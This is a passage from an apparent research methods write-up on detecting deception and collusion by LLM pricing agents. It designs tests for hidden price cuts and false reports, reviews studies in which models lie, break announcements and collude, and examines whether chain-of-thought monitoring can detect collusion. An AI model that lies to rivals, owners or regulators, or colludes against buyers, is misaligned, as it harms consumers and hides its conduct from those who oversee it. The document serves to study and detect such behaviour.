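3. In randomly chosen rounds, each agent receives a question from its rival: what price did you charge this round? The prompt shows the agent its true price. It can give a number, write something else or decline to answer.
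4. The rival reads the answer before it sets its next price.

An agent that decides not to keep the agreement can say so honestly by leaving it. The rival asks its questions at random because questions asked only after poor sales would seem like accusations and reveal the rival's suspicion.

A successful lie is profitable in this market. If the agent admits the cut and the rival responds by charging the Nash price, the agent earns about 0.22 in the next round. If the agent denies the cut and the rival believes the denial and stays at 1.90, the agent can charge 1.66 again and earn about 0.40. The difference is about four fifths of a round's Nash profit. These figures leave out the demand shocks.

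The demand shocks have to be large enough to hide a price cut when demand is strong. Here, that means raising or lowering the appeal of buying nothing by about 0.25. The rival still notices a cut when demand is weak, because it sells only 18 units, compared with at least 26 when both firms keep their promise.

The agent sets its price before the demand shock, then learns from its own sales whether demand was strong (68 units) or weak (48 units). Once both agents know the usual range of sales, the other agent could believe a denial after a strong round but not after a weak one. The program draws the shocks at random, so the price cuts should be similar in both kinds of round. If false reports are more common after strong rounds, the agent is probably lying when it expects to be believed.

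To compare hidden with visible cuts more directly, the experimenter can copy the session after the agent has set its price, as Tran and Yu do for forced cuts. In one copy, the agent answers as usual. In another, the prompt adds that the rival has already received a record of all prices, so lying is no longer useful. In a third, the experimenter asks the question and promises that no rival will see the answer. If the agent gives the experimenter its true price but gives its rival a false one, misreading the table is not enough to explain the false answer.

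Copying is better than running separate sessions with open and hidden prices because it lets the experimenter compare answers about the same cut. In separate sessions, agents may cut less often, or for different reasons, when rivals can see their prices.

Forced deviations are less suitable for this test. If the experimenter replaces a price of 1.90 with 1.66, the agent can truthfully reply that it meant to charge 1.90. Its answer shows how it describes an accident, but is only weak evidence of what an agent would say if it had chosen to cheat.

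### How many false reports are lies?

In an invented example, agents secretly cut their price in 100 rounds and keep their promise in another 100. They give false reports after 60 of the cuts and in 12 of the rounds without one. An agent that kept its promise has no cut to hide, so those 12 false reports come from misreadings and other careless errors. If agents make such errors equally often after a cut, errors would explain 12 of the 60 false reports, and concealment would explain at most the other 48.

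Even the 48 points may be too many, since errors can be more common after a cut. Consider an agent that always answers "1.90" without looking at its price, because that number is in the agreement. It gives a true answer in every round in which it charges 1.90 and a false one in every round in which it cuts. The difference would be 100 points, although the agent never intended to hide anything. An agent like this would give the same answer when its rival already had the price record, so the copies with visible prices help to detect it. Suppose that they produce the second row of this table, which is also invented:

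| False reports | After a cut | After a round without a cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cannot see the price | 60% | 12% | 48 points |
| Rival can see the price | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

Fifteen points of the difference remain when the rival can check and a lie is useless. The other 33 points depend on whether the rival can check. They are a cautious estimate of concealment, because some agents may keep denying a cut even when the rival can check, out of habit or in the hope that it won't look.

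The total number of false reports is a poor measure of deception when cuts are rare. If agents cut their price in 5 per cent of rounds and the first row of the table applies, 79 per cent of false reports come from rounds in which the agent had no cut to hide.

### The nearest experiments

As of October 2026, no published pricing experiment with language models appears to combine hidden price cuts with later reports about them. One version of Tran and Yu's trading game comes close to the design above. Traders could exchange messages and saw either each other's orders or only the total order flow, but Tran and Yu did not classify the messages as true or false.

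Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, checked 2,583 emails from 20 games of Vending-Bench Arena. They classified 12.6 per cent as misaligned, a category that includes threats, manipulation, price-fixing and false factual claims. False factual claims were the most common. To find them, the researchers used a language model to extract claims about things like prices, stock and past actions, and a program to compare those claims with the simulator's log. They then used a second language model call to check the sender's reasoning for signs of intent.

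The team had to leave out most claims about cash balances, because an agent's balance changes during the day and an honest statement can look false by the time the program checks it. A pricing experiment has the same problem if an agent can change its price between charging it and reporting it. Rivals in the Arena can also see each other's prices, so they can easily expose an agent that lies about its own price, and the emails provide little evidence about hidden cuts.

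Much of the other evidence is about what agents promise to do in the coming round. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for 10 rounds each, none of them about pricing. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, read the others' announcements, and then chose what to do. The table shows how often agents in single-model groups did not do what they had announced. The figures in brackets, calculated from the paper's figures, show the share of those cases in which the announcement had already differed from the private plan.

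| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

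Across the whole table, agents had already planned about four in five of their breaches. The rest look more like changes of mind, and GPT-5.2 accounts for more than half of them. In the first, second and fourth games, which have only two actions, an agent that chose its plan, announcement and action at random would have a bracketed figure of 50 per cent. The figures near 100 are well above that, but GPT-5.2's 32 per cent in El Farol Bar is below it and so isn't evidence of planning.

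Of the six games, the Diner's Dilemma is the closest to a pricing game. Five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 if all of them order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a lone diner who orders the expensive dish earns 6.80. The Llama agents broke nearly every announcement in this game by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, so they were cooperating even though their announcements were false. A pricing experiment should therefore record whether an agent charged more or less than it announced, because an agent that announces 1.66 and charges 1.90 has not cheated its rivals.

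The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of this game and only 6 per cent in the second. Their earnings stayed at about 2, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly began to admit it. The researchers call this "learning towards honesty". Since every agent saw all the actions after each round, a false announcement could fool the same partners only briefly. If prices were hidden, the agents would have less reason to stop lying, so these games may understate how long deception lasts.

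The profit from a lie also depends on which agent receives it. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round when it announced first, compared with 2.62 for the others, apparently because it treated their announcements as binding. A pricing experiment could give every model the same opportunity to profit from a lie by including sessions with a scripted rival that acts as if every report is true.

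In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played the same six games once instead of repeatedly. The prompt gave each agent its own announcement and those of the others, then asked for its action, so the agents did not choose what to promise. On average, models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The researchers sorted these departures by who would gain and lose if everyone else kept their word. Models departed 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so could benefit the agent without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it could benefit the agent only at the group's expense.

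A broken promise isn't always a lie. In one of the study's examples, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of 2 and the others 4 each. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses and nobody earns anything, but if the first catches 1 instead, the lake survives. The study counts this as a lie that benefits everyone, though most people would call it a sensible change of mind. Another broken promise was probably an error. In the log, Qwen3-30B catches five fish after announcing none, although its explanation ends with the conclusion that it should keep its promise.

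The sorting also depends on whether the group includes buyers. In the logit market, a price cut from 1.925 to 1.662 lowers the two firms' joint profit by 0.062 but benefits buyers by about 0.129.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues question whether experiments that ask agents for their plans exaggerate premeditation. The prompts in their ten-round games asked agents separately what they intended to do and what they would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Later prompts also showed each agent its earlier plan. For the new study, the team put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could write whatever they liked. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy.

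Agents with a shared goal sent deceptive messages more often (28.65 per cent of messages) than agents with competing goals (21.65 per cent). Among competing agents, rounds with planned deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by 4 to 1, and this ratio was roughly reversed among agents with a shared goal. When agents planned to deceive, they mostly withheld information. Depending on the group, 61 to 93 per cent of the planned rounds contained no deceptive message.

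The new study doesn't show that asking for a plan inflates premeditation in general. Its 4 to 1 ratio among competing agents is about the same as the four in five from the ten-round games, and it changed the model, the game and the goals at the same time. Its stronger result is that planned deception takes another form when agents can stay silent. If agents with nothing to gain from misleading each other send this many deceptive messages (28.65 per cent), an experimenter can't interpret a rate of false reports without control rounds.

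*Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a test in which an auditor questioned agents after they had acted, though the task was reviewing work and involved no prices. GPT-6-Luna agents that had learned to collude accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 cases even though a log of the work had not arrived. The auditor then asked whether the log had arrived and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. None of the agents lied. They admitted the fact that showed they had broken a rule, which is closer to open than to concealed defection. But a lie would have protected only the partner's reward, and an agent might be less honest when its own profit is at stake.

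### Misleading truths, silence and bluffs

An agent can hide a cut without saying anything false. After charging 1.66, it could write that demand seems weak this week, which may be true, and let its rival draw the wrong conclusion. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives a bargaining example, in which a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". The buyer didn't know the seller's minimum and could easily have taken the phrase as information about it, but nobody can prove from a log that a price is unfair.

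A direct question about the price makes such answers harder to give, but some agents will still avoid giving a number. The experimenter can then measure what the answer would lead a reader to believe. A separate model receives everything the rival knows and estimates the agent's price, once with the answer and once without. If the answer moves the estimate away from the true price, it is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. This test measures the answer's effect but cannot establish whether the agent intended to mislead.

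Refusals to answer should be counted separately. Under the definition used here, an agent that cuts its price and declines to answer has not concealed its defection, but its silence can still mislead a rival or reveal the cut. Suppose that agents cut their price in 20 per cent of rounds, and decline to answer after half of the cuts and after 5 per cent of the other rounds. A rival that knew these rates could infer from a refusal a 71 per cent chance of a cut. Forcing every agent to give a number would turn some of those refusals into lies, so the protocol itself would raise the measured rate of deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) avoids this with a market design in which sellers announce a strategy before each round and silence is one of the permitted announcements.

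In some games, the players expect to be misled. *Among Us* gives some players a role that they can keep secret only by bluffing, so the lies counted in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are part of playing well. Auctions are a less clear case. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports deception in 44 per cent of competitive interactions between bidders for art, but the models labelled their own tactics, and the examples include feigned lack of interest, which many human bidders would regard as fair play. A false answer to a direct question about a past price is harder to excuse as a bluff, particularly after a promise.

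An experimenter could vary the instructions so that they require truthful reports, don't mention truth, or allow agents to write anything. Two studies of other games compared the last two versions. According to *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a resource game made false declarations even when the prompt did not explicitly allow lying. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents also deceived by default, and explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without winning it more contracts. Requiring truthful reports would be the most informative version for pricing, because a false report would then break an instruction as well as a promise.

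### Does the agent deceive on its own account?

Telling an agent to put long-run profit first gives it a reason to lie in this market. *When Agents Lie* and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* give agents a similar reason by telling them to maximise their outcome. In the one-shot study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of no fish, took five, and explained that maximising its payout was the goal and that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". It would be a stretch to say that a model following its instructions exactly wishes to deceive.

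The instruction sets only the goal, though, and the agent chooses the means. An owner who asks a manager for profit hasn't asked for false reports. Some models also keep their word under the same instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in Weakest Link, a game in which agents do best by all making the same effort. But it broke 62 per cent of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, so whether even a single model lies depends on what it can gain by lying.

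Agents can also deceive without being told to maximise anything. The settlement agents had narrative goals, and the Arena agents had instructions to run their business profitably, which did not mention honesty or collusion. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that reinforcement learning made agents deceptive, although it rewarded them only for better bargaining results. An owner who bought such a model could write a neutral prompt and still get an agent that lies.

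An experimenter can separate some of these influences by changing the goal while keeping the market the same. If false reports disappear when the prompt asks for a reasonable profit and honest dealing, the original instruction probably caused them. If they continue, the model learned the behavior in training, or doesn't treat a false report to a competitor as dishonest.

Whom the agent would deceive also matters. Lying to a fellow cartel member may keep a price low for longer, which benefits buyers, but lying to the firm's owner or a regulator hides the agent's conduct from the people responsible for controlling it. Testers can have a rival, the owner and an auditor ask the same question about the price in separate copies of a session. An agent that misleads only its rivals is a much smaller safety problem than one that gives all three the same false answer.

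## Using the agents' written reasoning as evidence

No rival reads an agent's private notes, so the agent has less to gain by lying in them than in a message. *When Agents Lie* relied on this when it used private plans to distinguish planned breaches from changes of mind. But notes can mislead a researcher even when the agent isn't lying. A language model that sets its price by doubling its cost may write that it weighed demand and its competitor's likely response, because explanations of prices usually mention those factors.

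A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, this includes everything an agent writes before its price, including the plans and insights files. The next prompt includes those files, so what an agent writes in them can affect later prices. Lee and Park's agents also reason in writing before each price, but they never see that text again. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, does further reasoning that OpenAI hides, so Tran and Yu could search only the visible part of its replies.

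A researcher can check whether an agent's written reasoning describes what drives the price and whether the agent is truthful there about its aim. The reasoning may pass one check and fail the other. For example, an agent may correctly write that it watches its rival's price but leave out that it means to undercut that rival.

Asking a model directly about its aims is no substitute for examining its written reasoning. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it said no, but GPT-4 agents kept prices high in the researchers' experiment.

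### What GPT-4 wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues split the plans from their 42 main sessions into 88,419 sentences and found 239, about one in 370, that contained "price war" or "pricing war". They sorted these by meaning with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared each sentence with two reference points, one built from phrases about avoiding a price war and the other from phrases about starting one. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the reference point for avoiding one.

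P1 agents, whose prompt ending produced the higher prices, wrote about 60 per cent of these sentences but slightly less than half of all sentences. The researchers also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. P1 agents wrote relatively more about keeping prices in a profitable range and reacting to the competitor, while P2 agents wrote relatively more about undercutting and exploring. One group was about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way to do, so a plan can contain sentences with no bearing on the price.

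The counts are small, but they fit the idea that agents keep prices up to avoid price wars. The sessions produced about 25,200 plans, and fewer than 1% can have mentioned a price war. Agents also copy old plans forward, so one agent repeating itself could account for many of the 239 sentences.

Garra repeated the count with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found 1,610 sentences about price wars. His percentages imply that about 860 were closer to avoiding a price war and 750 were closer to starting one, though he notes that many in the second group discuss an aggressive response without recommending a war. P1 agents wrote 73.5 per cent of the first group, and P2 agents wrote 69.7 per cent of the second. The plans of a second model therefore also differ between the two prompt endings.

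Sentence counts can mislead when they cover different numbers of sessions. When Garra warned agents that a regulator was monitoring the market, sentences about price wars fell from 1,610 to 503, but the first count seems to cover 42 sessions and the second only 14. That would be about 38 sentences per session before the warning and 36 after it. The rate would then have barely changed, even though the P1 agents' markup over the Nash price fell by more than half.

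In the treatment with a hidden penalty, a search of the plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that the agents recognised the regulator. Prices came down anyway, because the penalty reduced the profits the agents saw. Their plans could be honest and still omit the cause of the lower prices, since the agents did not know it.

### Replacing the plan

To test whether the plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation:

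1. They chose three sentences about avoiding price wars from P1 agents' plans.
2. They took a finished session and reset it to the moment before one agent set its price in one of rounds 2 to 13.
3. They replaced that agent's plan with one of the three sentences and erased its insights file, in case the old insights contradicted the new plan.
4. They let the agent set a price and compared it with the price from the same round of the original session.

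Three sentences, 42 sessions, two agents and 12 rounds gave 3,024 observations. Prices were 0.039 higher on average after the implant. The researchers put this increase at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, which is the monopoly price minus cost. It is about 9 per cent of the difference between the Nash price and the monopoly price.

They then implanted four sentences about undercutting in the same rounds, for 4,032 observations, and prices fell by almost the same amount:

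| Implanted plan | All sessions | P1 sessions | P2 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The difference of 0.077 between the two implants must come mostly from the sentences themselves, because both implants involved the same erasures and ran in the same two months. The second experiment therefore answers much of the most obvious objection to the first, that the price could have moved because the insights and the rest of the old plan were erased, or because GPT-4 changed in the eight months or more between the original sessions and the implants. The split of that difference into a rise of 0.039 and a fall of 0.038 is less certain, because there was no control with a neutral sentence or an empty plan.

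Another limitation, which is harder to fix with the existing data, is that all three sentences about price wars also include an instruction to avoid deep cuts or constant undercutting. An agent that follows this instruction will charge more whether or not it expects retaliation. A better control would keep the instruction but change the reason, for example by telling the agent to avoid deep cuts because customers dislike unstable prices. If that raised prices just as much, mentioning a price war would have no additional effect.

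The implants also cover only the opening rounds, when an agent has little price history and its plan may matter more than later. They don't show what keeps prices high in rounds 251 to 300, where the researchers measured the main result. The 3,024 observations come from only 42 sessions, so they provide less evidence than 3,024 independent observations would.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the rise was smaller in P1 sessions because P1 agents are already disposed to avoid price wars, so another reminder adds little. The undercutting implants moved P1 agents further than P2 agents, which fits this explanation. But the researchers add that P1 agents usually don't express this disposition in sentences about price wars. If so, most of the agents' concern about price wars affects prices without appearing in the text, and a search for mentions of price wars will miss it.

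Even a perfect implantation experiment would show only that writing a fear of price wars into an agent's reasoning can lead it to set a higher price. An agent may be deterred by the prospect of a price war without ever punishing anyone itself, as were the agents that Tran and Yu trained against a copying rival.

### Writing about price wars and waging them

Tran and Yu could compare agents' words with their responses to forced price cuts. They counted how many replies, including visible reasoning, contained "price war" or a form of "retaliate":

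| Agents | Replies with these words | Punished a forced cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | yes |
| GPT-5.2, only current round counts | 2% | no |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 15% | no |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, only current round counts | 9% | no |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | no |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | no |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 0% | yes |

GPT-5.2 wrote about retaliation and did retaliate. It stopped doing both when the researchers removed its incentive to consider later rounds, so this model's written reasoning is informative about its behaviour. Qwen3-8B with reasoning mentioned price wars in about one reply in seven but responded to price cuts no more than a firm that maximises only its current profit. It still mentioned price wars in 9 per cent of replies when later rounds didn't count and a price war could no longer hurt it.

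The last row shows the opposite error. These agents made no price cuts in their main sessions, so they had no reason to write about retaliation, and a regulator who searched their text for it would find nothing.

Specific rules are more informative than keywords. Tran and Yu read every agent's final plan and looked for a rule to match a rival's lower price, at least within some range. They found one in 9 of 16 plans by GPT-5.2, 6 of 40 by gpt-oss-20b and 2 of 32 by the larger gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss rules mostly covered prices near the Nash level, where matching a cut is nearly the most profitable response anyway, and those agents didn't match forced cuts.

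The agents' words and actions differed even more in the trading game. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, they proposed acting together 79 to 84 per cent of the time. Yet they ordered far more than they would in the Nash equilibrium and lost money, when ordering less would have earned both of them a profit. None of them punished a deviation or threatened to.

A person also has to read the matches from a keyword search. In 382,700 notes and reasoning texts from traders not instructed to punish, Tran and Yu found 48 uses of "punish". All 48 were about how the market would respond to a large order, and none concerned a rival.

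### Testing whether the stated reasons match the prices

Lee and Park (September 2026) defined a numerical measure for each of the two questions about text. Structural faithfulness measures how closely the causes an agent names match patterns in the data. Intent faithfulness measures how closely the agent's stated stance, competitive or cooperative, matches its prices.

The study tested nine models in markets with two firms and eight of them in markets with three. Copies of the same model ran all the firms in a market, and each session lasted 300 rounds. Agents saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit. One version of the prompt set long-run profit as the goal, and another added a line that a lower price might attract customers. The published prompts don't include the cost of a unit, which may help explain why some smaller models sold below cost.

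With two firms, the researchers measured structural faithfulness in four steps:

1. A separate language model read each round's reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as a claim that the competitor's price affects the agent's sales. A claim counted if it appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
2. Statistical tests looked for links in the recorded prices, sales and profits. The main one was Granger causality, which asks whether past values of one variable improve a forecast of another beyond what that variable's own past provides. A second method, PCMCI+, also looked for links within the same round.
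3. The researchers kept only links among four variables that every model wrote about: the agent's price, its rival's price, its own sales and its own profit.
4. They calculated J, the number of links found in both the text and the data divided by the number found in either, and φ, the share of common links with the same direction in both.

The score is

(3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

and it is 1 when the text and the data agree completely. The paper describes a further rescaling that would make 0 the lowest score, but most of its published figures fit the formula above, in which complete disagreement still scores 0.17.

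With three firms, the researchers used a simpler measure. They drew a link from one firm to another if the first firm's reasoning mentioned the second often enough. They then compared these links with the results of Granger tests between the firms' prices.

For intent, which they measured with two firms, a program used word lists to label each round's reasoning competitive, cooperative or neutral. It labelled the agent's price competitive if it was clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral otherwise. The researchers then compared the shares of the three labels over the whole session, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If S holds the shares for the text, B the shares for the prices and M the average of the two, this is

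½ × KL(S, M) + ½ × KL(B, M)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Model | Profit score, two firms | Structural score | Intent divergence | Profit score, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
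| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −1.57 |

Sonnet 4.5 earned the most. Lee and Park concluded from its low intent divergence that it reported its cooperative intent accurately, although the causes it named matched the data poorly. GPT-5 had the best structural score and still earned more than the Nash profit in both kinds of market. Lee and Park therefore argue that reading the chain of thought can't be the only safeguard against collusion. A regulator who looked for agents with muddled accounts of their reasons would miss GPT-5.

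Lee and Park's profit scores for two firms need correcting because they use benchmark profits of 0.183 and 0.316, while the market they describe produces 0.223 and 0.337. On their scale, two firms at the Nash price would score 0.30. With the correct benchmarks, Sonnet 4.5 scores about 0.79, GPT-5 0.30 and Haiku 4.5 0.08. Mistral 7B falls below the Nash level. The order of the models stays the same.

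A deeper problem is that the structural score mostly tests whether an agent understands the market. Four variables form six pairs, and the market itself links the variables in five of those pairs, since prices determine sales and profits for any seller. Only the sixth pair, the two prices, directly concerns how the agent responds to its rival. An agent could describe the five market links correctly, omit a response to its rival that the data show, and still score 0.92, almost as high as GPT-5. The model that extracted the claims could also confuse the two firms. In a hand check of 40 texts, 13 of its 18 false claims named the wrong cause, for example by attributing an effect of the agent's own price to the competitor's price.

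A successful cartel's steady prices can also make its agents' written reasoning look unfaithful, because Granger tests need prices that move. In the three-firm market, Sonnet 4.5 agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds. In one session they all wrote about each other, but the tests found only one of the six possible links between firms. The agents may have watched each other closely and had nothing to respond to. The three-firm figures also need checking. In a session where all six links appeared in both the GPT-5 agents' text and their prices, the published formula gives an overlap of 1, but the paper reports 0.68.

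The intent measure can go wrong in the same situation. If two firms both hold their price at 1.925, neither prices above the other, so the program labels every round neutral. If each firm also wrote in every round that it wanted to cooperate on a high price, its divergence would be 1, the worst possible score, even though it was doing what it wrote. An agent with neutral text and the same steady price would score 0. Because the measure compares totals for a whole session, it also can't show whether an agent priced cooperatively in the rounds when it wrote about cooperating. The finding about Sonnet 4.5 is plausible, but a round-by-round comparison that counted a steady high price as cooperation would be much stronger evidence.

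I think the title's claim that monitoring cannot detect collusion goes further than the paper's results. Lee and Park didn't have anyone read the texts and try to pick out the collusive sessions. If the most collusive model writes openly about cooperating, a reader looking for intent might detect the collusion. The structural score had no significant relationship with profit across the nine models (a rank correlation of −0.30), but with so few models only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been significant. The experiment does show, more narrowly, that an agent can describe its market well and still charge high prices. It can't show whether any of these agents would punish a price cut, because the researchers never forced one.

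### Turning a sentence into a test

Written reasoning is most useful when it predicts something the experimenter can check. In the session where two copies of GPT-5.2 charged 2.56, one agent's plan contained a rule to match the competitor's price exactly if it fell below 2.55, and to return to 2.56 once the competitor had charged at least 2.55 for two rounds in a row. If the agent follows this rule, it should ignore a forced cut to 2.55, match a cut to 2.50, and return to 2.56 after the competitor has charged at least 2.55 for two rounds. A standard 10 per cent cut would test only one of these three predictions.

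The experimenter can also delete the rule and force the same cut again. In the session where both firms charged 1.81, Tran and Yu kept the notes and changed the goal, which showed that the rule alone doesn't produce the matching. Keeping the goal and deleting the rule would show whether the matching depends on the rule. If the rival still matches the cut, the note describes a tendency the model has anyway. This version of implantation avoids the problem with Fish and colleagues' design because it changes nothing else in the agent's files.

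Experimenters can test directly whether agents report what drives their prices by adding a known influence to the prompt. According to Lee and Park, Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models mention their use of a hint inserted in the prompt less than 20 per cent of the time. A similar test in a pricing game could use the irrelevant reference price of 1.34 that Tran and Yu added to their prompts. The experimenter already knows that it changes prices, and would only have to count how many of the affected agents mention it. If few do, an agent's failure to mention some other cause is weak evidence that the cause had no effect.

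Whoever codes the text should do so without seeing the prices or the results of the forced cuts, because a vague sentence about "stability" seems more like collusion when read next to a monopoly price. Tran and Yu used a language model to label the traders' notes and had two people label 100 of them to check its labels. The two people agreed closely with each other, but the model's labels were weak at identifying whether a trader was trying to infer its rival's strategy. That label matters a great deal when prices are hidden, so a study of secret price cuts would need more human readers.

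## Running enough sessions and judging how far the result carries

Tran and Yu trained a small model to set prices against itself, then had two copies play 40 sessions of 100 rounds. All but two of the 8,000 prices were exactly cost plus 0.50. We can predict that agent's prices almost perfectly from these sessions, but we learn very little about what a second training run would produce. The nine agents trained against the cheating rival differed only in their random numbers, yet some enforced a high price when paired with a copy and others drove prices down to cost. The training seed is therefore the unit of replication for a trained agent.

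Experiments with a prompted model repeat sessions rather than training runs, so the session is the unit of analysis. An agent reads its own past prices and notes, so a high price in round 60 makes a high price in round 61 likely. The two firms in a session also react to each other, so their prices are not independent. Fish and colleagues therefore used only one firm from each session when they tested whether their two prompt endings led to different prices.

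The margin of error depends heavily on whether a researcher treats sessions or rounds as independent. In Tran and Yu's eight sessions with GPT-5.2, the firms earned 1.18, 1.15, 0.61, 1.47, 1.18, 1.29, 0.71 and 1.50 times the Nash profit, with an average of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 8 and multiplying by 2.365, the t value for eight observations, gives a margin of 0.27. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 0.87 to 1.41, which includes the Nash level of 1. A researcher who treated the 400 scored rounds as independent would get a margin of about 0.03 and conclude that profits were clearly above the Nash level.

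Forced price cuts raise the same problem. The researchers made three 10 per cent cuts in each GPT-5.2 session, but their main run saved only summaries, so they couldn't check how similar the three responses were. When they assumed the worst case, that all three were identical, the margin around the average response of 1.01 grew from 0.11 to 0.24. Saving the result of every cut would have made this assumption unnecessary.

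### How little eight or nine runs can establish

Two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions settled at cartel-like prices. An exact 95 per cent interval for the true share p has a lower limit at which two or more such sessions would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.032

At the upper limit, two or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ + 28p²(1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.651

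The model might therefore reach a cartel-like price in 3 to 65 per cent of sessions. If it did so in 10 out of 40 sessions, the range would narrow to roughly 13 to 41 per cent.

Copies from four of the nine training seeds enforced a high price, and the same method gives an interval of 14 to 79 per cent for the true share. Four or more successes would have a probability of 2.5 per cent if the true share were 13.7 per cent, and four or fewer would have the same probability if it were 78.8 per cent. The interval is slightly optimistic because it treats the count of four as certain, but in a repeat of the test, a price cut against one of those four pairs was profitable.

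A count of zero also leaves the true rate very uncertain when there are few games. Claude Opus 5.5 and its rivals formed no cartel in four games of Vending-Bench Arena, but the upper confidence limit on the rate of cartel formation is 60 per cent.

Samples tend to be smallest for the models that firms are most likely to use. Tran and Yu ran 40 sessions of 200 rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model in about an hour on one graphics processor. With GPT-5.2, they paid for every call and stopped at eight sessions.

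Repeating a whole condition is a useful check on these intervals. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each answer and only the current round counted, the price index was 0.69 ± 0.18 in one set of sessions and 0.39 ± 0.19 in another that differed only in its random seeds. The gap is a little larger than chance usually produces. With the ordinary long-run goal, the two sets gave 0.50 and 0.48. Someone who had only one of the sets would think that making only the current round count either raised prices or lowered them, depending on the set.

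### Copies with no intervention

Running two copies of a market without forcing a price cut in either shows how far they would drift apart anyway. Web companies run the same check, called an A/A test, by comparing two identical versions of a page.

In Tran and Yu's check, copies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls on a local server but in only 23 to 45 per cent through OpenAI's interface, where the average difference between them was −0.024 ± 0.047.

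The noise widens the intervals. If two copies give identical answers until one reads about a price cut, any later difference comes from the cut, and a few cuts can reveal a small response. If their answers are unrelated, the difference has twice the variance of a single answer. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent cuts, so halving it takes four times as many. A response of 0.03 would be too small to detect given the noise Tran and Yu measured through the interface, but the response of 0.58 from GPT-5.4-nano traders instructed to punish stood out clearly.

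Every forced-cut test also includes a small version of this check, without extra runs. In the round of the cut, the rival hasn't seen the new price yet, so its price should be the same in both copies. For GPT-5.2, the average differences in that round were 0.002 and −0.009 per unit of the cut.

### Which rounds and sessions to score

A short window at the end of a session leaves out more of the opening drift, but it gives more weight to a brief price war or a stray experiment. In one GPT-5.2 session, the price index averaged 1.41 over rounds 51 to 100 and 0.50 over the last ten. Prices appear to be above the monopoly level in the longer window and halfway between the benchmarks in the shorter one. Across all eight sessions, switching to the last ten rounds lowers the average index from 1.23 to 1.08.

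A session that is still drifting has no settled price, whichever window of rounds is used to measure it. Tran and Yu labelled a session as falling if its index had dropped by more than 0.2 over the last 20 rounds, and two of the eight sessions did. An experimenter can report such sessions separately or extend every session until it passes a stability test. Extending only the sessions with surprising results would bias the average. Bichler and colleagues faced a similar problem with ordinary learning algorithms, some of which needed millions of rounds to settle. They recorded when each market's price entered the competitive range and stayed there, and counted the runs that had not done so after 10 million rounds.

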